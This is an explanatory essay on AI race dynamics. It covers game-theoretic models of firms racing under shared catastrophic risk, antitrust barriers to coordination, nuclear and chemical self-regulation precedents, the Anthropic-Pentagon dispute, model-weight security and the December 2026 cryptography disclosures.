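*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical firms during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm decides once what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The more computing power a firm uses for capability research, the sooner it finishes the takeoff period.

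Finishing sooner is dangerous, because a catastrophe at any one firm would wipe out all three. Safety researchers learn something every month that makes all later models less dangerous, so a slower firm has more safety knowledge when it reaches each new level of capability. A slower firm also spends longer at each level with a model that might go wrong, which adds risk, but with Gan's numbers going slower still reduces the total risk.

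Suppose one of the three firms speeds up and slightly raises the risk of catastrophe. All three would lose everything in a catastrophe, so two thirds of the added expected loss falls on the other two. But the firm that sped up keeps the whole gain from arriving early. It gets its profits sooner and has a better chance of winning commercial leadership, which only one firm can have.

Much of that gain is a loss to the firm's rivals. If all three firms arrived a month earlier, their chances of winning would not change. A common rule makes all three move together, so the prize no longer gives any of them a reason to hurry, and they take the full danger into account.

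### The price of a month's delay

Gan compares the two situations by asking how much safer an extra month of delay would have to make the world for firms to accept it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | The value of a month: how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole takeoff period | Depends on how fast the firms are going |
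| r | The monthly discount rate: how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later | 0.25% |
| N | The number of firms | 3 |
| κ (kappa) | How much a head start helps: each month multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5 | 0.075 per month |
| π (pi) | The prize's share of everything the firms stand to gain | 0.5 |

Firms under a common rule accept another month of delay if V ≥ r, but a racing firm accepts it only if V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

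The first hurdle is 0.25 percent. The second, which applies to the racing firm, is the sum of Nr and κ(N−1)π. Nr is 3 × 0.25 percent, or 0.75 percent, and κ(N−1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. The sum is 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3, and is 33 times the first hurdle.

The second formula is easier to follow from one firm's point of view. Suppose each of three firms is worth $1 billion without the prize, the prize is worth another $3 billion, and each firm has a one-in-three chance of winning it. Each firm's expected value is then $2 billion. If one firm delays by a month while its rivals don't, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it $50 million, or 2.5 percent of its expected value. Getting its money a month late costs another 0.25 percent. In return, the firm removes only a third of V, the hazard that a month's delay by all three firms would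 remove. The delay is worth it only if V is at least three times the total cost of 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent.

Cumulative hazard is easy to convert into the probability of a catastrophe. A month that just met the racing firm's hurdle would lower that probability from 75 percent to about 73 percent if all three firms took it. Under a common rule, the firms would take a month even if it lowered the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

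### What happens in the model

These are the main results with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five firms racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two firms racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
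| Three firms, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule here is the one that would be best for the firms, since Gan doesn't count the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The rule is also close to a complete halt. Progress continues only because computing power doubles every six months, so that by the end, 0.06 percent of a firm's computers provide more computing power than the whole firm had at the start. It is hard to believe that investors would keep funding this growth for almost six years while capability research was nearly at a standstill. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what people have proposed, and it leaves the risk at 47 percent.

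If only one firm adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. But by Gan's formulas the careful firm finishes in 69 months and its rivals in about 20, which cuts its chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1 percent. Gan also finds that when the prize is smaller compared with what the firms are worth without it, rivals respond to a small slowdown by one firm by speeding up.

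A promise by all three firms to go slowly would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. The White House Accord includes no such promise, so in the model it does not slow the race.

The accord might still make companies put more effort into safety, and Gan's results here are more encouraging. If every firm had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk from racing would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, a slightly bigger improvement than when one firm slows down alone. The risk would fall further if the firms didn't respond to the safer conditions by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which leaves none for customers. They can do this only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the firms' goals. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less, and the safety requirement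 might achieve more. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63 percent if the firms kept their old speed. But they would speed up, and the risk would end at 66 percent.

Gan also describes a way to slow the race without a rule. If every firm immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no firm could get ahead, and all of them would share the same frontier and its dangers. They would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Any delay or secret research would bring back the reason to race. Foreign rivals could also read what the firms published, and Gan's model leaves this out, which is a serious omission for risks that come from competition between states.

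### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. To set how much a head start improves a firm's odds, Gan assumed that racing firms would use half their computing power for capability research, then calculated how much a head start would have to help for them to choose to use that much. The 8.3 percent hurdle therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize must be if companies race that hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

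If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, an improvement of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing firm's hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Firms following the common rule use 0.72 percent of their computing power for capability research, which gives a takeoff of about 48 months under Gan's formula for arrival dates.

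The prize also matters less in this case. At 75 percent, it accounts for about 65 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule. (The share depends on whether one removes the prize or the shared danger first, so Gan averages the two results.) At 25 percent, the prize accounts for 44 percent, and most of the difference comes from firms ignoring the harm they might do to one another.

The calibration fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the danger at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because no value of κ then makes firms choose to spend exactly half their computing power on research. Firms still race in these cases. With a nine-month takeoff and the original κ, they race even faster, and the risk is 77 percent. When the danger is very low, impatience and the shared hazard push firms past 50 percent even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median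 estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe, which is below the 11.8 percent threshold, although Gan argues that a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future.

The case for delay depends most on the assumption that safety researchers make good use of the extra time. If they learned nothing, every month of delay would only add to the time spent with dangerous models, and neither racing firms nor firms under a common rule would slow down. Gan's main version assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, so someone who thinks the research would stall without access to the most advanced models has a good reason to doubt the case for delay.

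### When firms might slow down without a government

In Gan's model, a firm picks one speed for the whole takeoff and can't change it when a rival breaks a promise. Real companies watch each other and react. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can do this and ask when they would hold back purely out of self-interest.

Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete stop to top speed, and can see how far the other has got. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, rises at a steady rate slower than top speed. There is no danger as long as both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader goes above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and this becomes more likely the further above it the leader goes. Two firms that have reached the threshold can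 stay safe by "pacing", which means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

Whether they do so depends on four quantities. The speed of safety progress, as a fraction of top speed, is g. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's AI improves, and α is larger than β. Finally, λ measures the danger of racing. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting from the threshold exactly as unattractive as the actual, rising danger does. There are three cases:

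- If λ is less than (1−g)(α−β), the firms race, and they cannot keep up permanent pacing.
- If λ is between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, the firms may either race or pace. Both are equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own.
- If λ is more than (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The term 1−g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of pacing. When both firms race, each one's profits grow at α−β for every unit of extra progress, because the rival's progress reduces the gain. Both firms prefer to race if the danger is smaller than this joint gain, and both would be better off pacing if it is larger. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless compares the danger with α, because slowing down alone would sacrifice its own progress without slowing its rival's.

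One of the paper's examples falls in the middle case. Safety advances at half of top speed, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Relative to its starting profits, the leader earns 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races. That small difference is enough to make it race. If the rival would instead catch up and then pace too, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety and leave both firms better off. The two cases differ only in what the firms expect of each other.

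Firms can sustain the better outcome, in which both pace, if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under fairly general conditions, this threat works whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race.

The pacing strategy would be awkward for a real company because a leader that slows down has to let its rival catch up, and because the firms have to begin in time. If they are already too far above the threshold, they lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race instead. Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

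Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly races can then build up a lead before its rival reacts. If safety advances at half of top speed and the delay is six months, this lead is worth three months of work at top speed, and the firm keeps it even after its rival starts to race. Firms can't sustain pacing when the danger is low, however short the delay, but they can when the danger is high, however long the delay. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal research, which would shorten the delay or remove it.

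### Where the models disagree

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because their models make different assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, which gives them a reason to keep a bargain, while Gan's firms can't, so each takes the others' speed as given. In Gan's model only one firm can win the prize, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let both firms go on earning and let a follower catch up. Every speed in Gan's model also carries some danger, so no firm can make itself safe just by keeping to a known limit.

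The more hopeful model's most doubtful assumption is that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Companies disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, and their tests often can't show whether a model has one. A company could race well past the threshold while believing it was still below it. There are also more than two frontier companies, and a bargain is harder to keep when any one of several firms might have broken it.

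Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the one that comes second gets almost nothing. If the first player's system causes a catastrophe, both players suffer equally, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice between going first and going second. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe would not deter anyone and would only widen the range of cases in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

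The conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. A company that believes this has little reason to hold back, since its restraint would save nobody. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that restraint by one firm can lead the other to show restraint, and find that more danger makes firms more careful. Neither assumption is obviously right about today's companies. Amodei's rivals endorsed a slowdown within hours, which suggests that they do not regard a race as inevitable, but an endorsement on social media commits them to very little.

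Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and making the winner share the prize. Liability would have to be about twice the loss one player would suffer in the catastrophe, and nobody could collect it after an existential disaster. Tan argues that the threat of liability could still discourage reckless deployment. Sharing the prize looks more practical, and it fits Gan's finding that the prize drives much of the race when the danger is high.

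### What happened in the chemical and nuclear industries

Other industries have tried to restrain themselves after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. A few years later the American industry's trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a new programme of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities.

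Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal data on toxic emissions from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. They found no sign that the programme had sped up its members' environmental improvement, and members improved more slowly than chemical companies outside it. The association didn't seriously threaten to expel companies that ignored the codes, and at that time it did not require outside audits. A company could therefore gain a better reputation from membership while leaving the expense to others.

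The programme may have done better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that taking part had cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds. The two results are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. A company is likely to follow a voluntary code more closely when it would bear the damage itself. This gives reason to hope that voluntary codes would help prevent AI failures that would mainly hurt the developer, but not catastrophes that would mostly harm others.

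Nuclear operators went much further. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant, watch people at work, compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to chief executives across the industry, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave it much of the credit for safer plants. His title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any one plant could end the industry.

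Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. Companies also had a financial incentive to satisfy INPO, because their mutual insurer required them to belong to it and considered its grades when setting premiums.

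Companies that ignored INPO's nuclear inspectors risked the disapproval of other chief executives, higher insurance costs and, above all, a regulator that could close a plant. Responsible Care's codes sounded just as serious, but companies faced no comparable penalty for ignoring them. It is hard to say how much INPO achieved by itself, since the regulator also became stricter after 1979. But Peach Bottom suggests that peer review works best when the company knows that somebody with legal power may act on the same facts.

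The White House Accord has auditors but no penalties, so in this respect it is closer to Responsible Care. It would be more like the nuclear system if an insurer or a regulator could act on the auditors' findings.

Even then, the comparison would make AI companies look better able to restrain themselves than they are. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area. They lost little by telling one another how to run a reactor safely, and none of them could gain hugely by being first. In Gan's terms, they shared a hazard but were not in a contest. Frontier AI companies share a hazard and are also in a contest, so they would probably need stronger sanctions than the nuclear operators did, especially to enforce a limit on speed.

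### What antitrust law allows

American companies also face a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to release better products more slowly looks a lot like one.

Amodei anticipated this in the September essay, which asked the US government to mediate between companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying customers across the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports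 that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Those statements may not amount to an agreement, since several executives publicly approving of an idea is weaker evidence than a contract or a secret meeting. But the companies now have good reason to be careful about saying anything more specific to each other.

Some forms of cooperation are legally riskier than others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause if models cross a danger threshold. The first few resemble ordinary research cooperation, which courts usually judge by weighing its benefits and harms to competition. A joint pause is harder to defend because it directly limits what the companies produce, but it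 matters most in both economic models. Felstead adds that even a mistaken fear of prosecution could discourage companies from working together.

A safety motive may not protect competing firms from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. One unnamed expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a possible barrier to weighing AI safety against lost competition. Another points to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out.

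Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts oppose a special exemption for AI but would welcome guidance from the government. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Evan Miller, a lawyer, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than they suppose, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer some protection for joint safety work. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are also revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Guidance would help with testing and sharing information, but it would help less with a slowdown, because customers could still sue even if the Justice Department did not object.

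The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the worry is reasonable. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect them from newcomers, and an exemption would let them coordinate while they were protected. The administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Europe may be no more welcoming, since the EU's top competition official has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition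 Mitigates Risk*.

This suspicion is a reason to be wary of letting companies choose their own speed limit, but not to reject limits altogether. If Congress set one for every company, the companies would not need an agreement with each other, and the plaintiffs in California say they don't object to companies asking Congress to do so.

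## Whether rules for firms can contain risks between states

A speed limit that Congress set for American AI companies would not apply to the Chinese government, and it might not apply to the American armed forces either. This is one example in a more general argument that rules for firms cannot contain the risks that come from competition between states. The argument has three premises:

1. Some of these risks come from decisions that only governments take, such as how to use AI in war, whom to spy on, which exports to restrict and whether to run a state AI programme.
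2. A framework reaches only the companies that adopt it or fall under the law behind it.
3. A government can press a company to set its limits aside.

If these premises are true, some of the risk will remain however well companies follow their rules. The rules could still be useful by reducing it.

### Decisions that only governments take

The European Union's AI Act puts some of the strictest duties in the world on AI companies, but it does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses governments fear most in each other. The exclusion covers private companies as well as governments, so a contractor that builds a targeting system for an army is also exempt. If the contractor also sells the system to civilians, it has to comply with the Act, but the army's own use remains exempt.

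Part of the reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The lawmakers also wrote in the preamble that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. They expected rules between states, rather than rules for firms, to deal with military AI.

Governments make some other decisions themselves. The US Commerce Department decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and Chinese officials may see the department's restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back, however carefully Nvidia behaves. Intelligence agencies choose their own targets. If the United States built a government laboratory to reach AGI first, as the congressional commission on China proposed, the laboratory would not have to adopt any company's safety framework.

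But governments may be mostly reacting to what a few companies do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could show restraint in developing powerful AI, accepts that American companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build it. It also cites research on how people can view private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's. If Chinese officials see a new OpenAI model as an increase in American power, OpenAI's release schedule contributes to the security dilemma, and a rule that slowed OpenAI down could ease it. A writer quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and argues that the real race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States.

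Companies have also encouraged officials to believe in a race with China. When the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition", and Anthropic pointed to China's efforts to build powerful systems with civilian and military uses, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

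*When the Chips Are Down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, April 2026) describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the race. The term fits companies that at once sell AI to a government, warn it about its rival and lobby it over regulation. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company with such a contract gains if officials believe its warnings about China, though the warnings may still be correct.

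This objection is partly right, because American companies' speed and lobbying probably do make the rivalry worse. But a rule for firms would have to limit their speed to make much difference, and current frameworks set no general limit on speed and don't restrict lobbying at all. Officials also have their own reasons to worry about China. Journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* recalled that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to the subject of China. Companies don't all want the same policies either. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports and Nvidia against them, and the government has had to choose between them.

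The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) assigned the most responsibility for 24 AI risks to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated competitive dynamics among the most severe of these risks. If nobody took further measures against AI risks, they gave it on average a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. With practical measures in place, they put the chance at 10 percent or less. But the survey counted races between companies as well as between states as competitive dynamics, so it can't show how far rules for firms would address the danger.

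### Companies and models outside the rules

A framework cannot bind companies that have not adopted it and have no legal duty to follow it, including leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

A company's own rules can also fail once other people have copies of its model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms of use prohibited this and the company called the work unauthorised, but it had no practical way to enforce the terms or take the model back. A few days later Meta announced an exception allowing American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

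Supporters of rules for firms can answer that a law often reaches further than it appears to. The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so a Chinese developer that wants European customers has to comply. Companies may also prefer to build one product that meets the strictest standard than a different one for each country. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so a law can cover most of the danger without reaching many companies.

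This works only as long as companies want access to the European market enough to comply. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from Europe because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment, and a Chinese company could do the same. Covering the leading companies would also gain only limited time if the others are months behind. Above all, the European market gives the EU no influence over a model that a developer builds only for its own country's armed forces, since it is never sold in Europe and the Act would exempt it anyway.

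### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to make an American company drop its limits on military use, and the company refused. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used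 Claude.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing laws. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

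Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

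Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic said that no punishment would change its position and that it would go to court.

The formal letter that followed was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the letter affected only the use of Claude in contracts with the department, and offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the changeover. The department also didn't act as if it feared sabotage. On the day the letter arrived, a senior official there emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos,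 the company's model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation made under one of the laws. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

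On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

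On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

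### What the dispute shows about government pressure

Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, which is the best evidence against the third premise. A company with many other customers and access to independent courts can refuse its own government, although Anthropic estimates the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

But Anthropic's refusal restricted the use of its own model more than it restrained the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most points, wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. If one company refuses and a less demanding competitor takes the contract, the government can still do what the first company prohibited. To prevent this, all the leading companies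 would have to refuse together, and Hegseth's order to put the same clause in every contract makes that less likely.

The two prohibitions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, also covered only part of what a rival state would worry about. Autonomous weapons matter a great deal between states, but mass surveillance of Americans is a domestic danger. Anthropic's policy allowed offensive cyber operations, which probably threaten China more than US domestic surveillance does.

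The government's supporters think a company should not have this power at all. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The democratic argument for this view is reasonable, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But if companies have no right to set limits on military AI, those limits would have to come from national law or agreements between governments.

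Chinese companies are less able than American ones to resist their government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer suing the army and winning. If companies in both countries adopted a limit on military use, it would therefore be unreliable in the United States and would offer almost no protection in China.

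### Protecting model weights from a foreign state

Rules for firms are more useful against theft. A foreign intelligence service decides whether to try to steal a model's weights, but the company that holds them largely determines how difficult the theft will be. The company can limit who has access, keep the weights on fewer machines, check its staff and suppliers, and watch for large transfers of data.

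*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights and described five levels of security. A company at the lowest level can keep out amateurs. The highest level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, which might spend years and up to a billion dollars on a single target. RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

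A firm's own employees may also steal its AI secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres, but not model weights, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

A rule requiring strong security would reduce the risk of theft, even without the foreign state's agreement. The rule could also make it easier for American companies to slow down. A company that slows down gives up part of its lead, and if a rival can also steal its best model, it may have no lead left. With good security, it could spend more time on safety without losing its whole lead.

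Strong security could also increase suspicion. If a company hides its most advanced work well enough to defeat foreign spies, foreign governments will know less about what it has built, and a cautious one will assume the worst. The protection still seems worth having, since a stolen model would give dangerous abilities to people who had agreed to no safeguards. But only governments can decide what to show each other to reduce the suspicion.

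### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods. They are also restricting access to cryptographic research, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

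Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret. In December, the weaknesses were in cryptography that people already relied on, and the companies told their government before they told the public.

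On safety, the companies did well. They tested their models before release, found a danger, gave defenders time to prepare and kept the details from criminals. It is hard to think of a better result from the kind of testing that safety frameworks require.

Chinese officials may see the same events differently. For some time, the US government knew about the weaknesses and the Chinese government presumably did not. The National Security Agency, which issued a public warning on 2 December, protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes. There is no public evidence that it used the discovery to spy on anyone, but Chinese officials can't be sure that it didn't, and neither company can reassure them. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the companies and the Trump administration coordinated their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting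 warnings. Coordinating was sensible during a scare, but it makes the companies look more like part of the American state.

A different rule for firms would not have solved the problem. Publishing everything would have helped criminals as well as defenders, and telling every government in private would have given every intelligence service the same advantage. Someone has to decide which foreign governments to tell and when, and the companies left that decision largely to the US government. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after the United States briefed it, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

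The companies' discretion may not last long either. They wrote in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a developer elsewhere could find the same weaknesses and tell its own government or no one.

### A promise by companies about attacks by states

In April 2018, 34 technology companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco, tried to deal with state cyberattacks by signing the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect their customers everywhere and not to help any government launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and businesses. The year before, two destructive attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, had spread around the world, and Western governments blamed them on North Korea and Russia respectively. Brad Smith of Microsoft had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" between governments, but the companies could sign their accord without one.

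More than a hundred other companies joined later. But Google, Apple and Amazon did not sign at the start, and neither did any company from Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The accord has no inspections or penalties.

The accord's main limitation is that a state can attack without a signatory's help. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American software company, and used it to get into several US government departments. The hackers also got into Microsoft, the accord's most prominent supporter. Such attacks show that a promise about companies' conduct can do little to restrain a government that has its own hackers. They do not prove that the accord failed, since the companies never promised to stop them and nobody knows how many governments asked a signatory for help and were refused.

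AI companies have more influence than this when a state uses their products. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and warned the victims. A state can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, although it may have to use a weaker one.

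In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they called for collective action to strengthen defences. Better defences would help against both criminals and states. Companies can build them without any government's permission, but they cannot make a government stop its own attacks.

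### Which risks firm rules remove, reduce or leave

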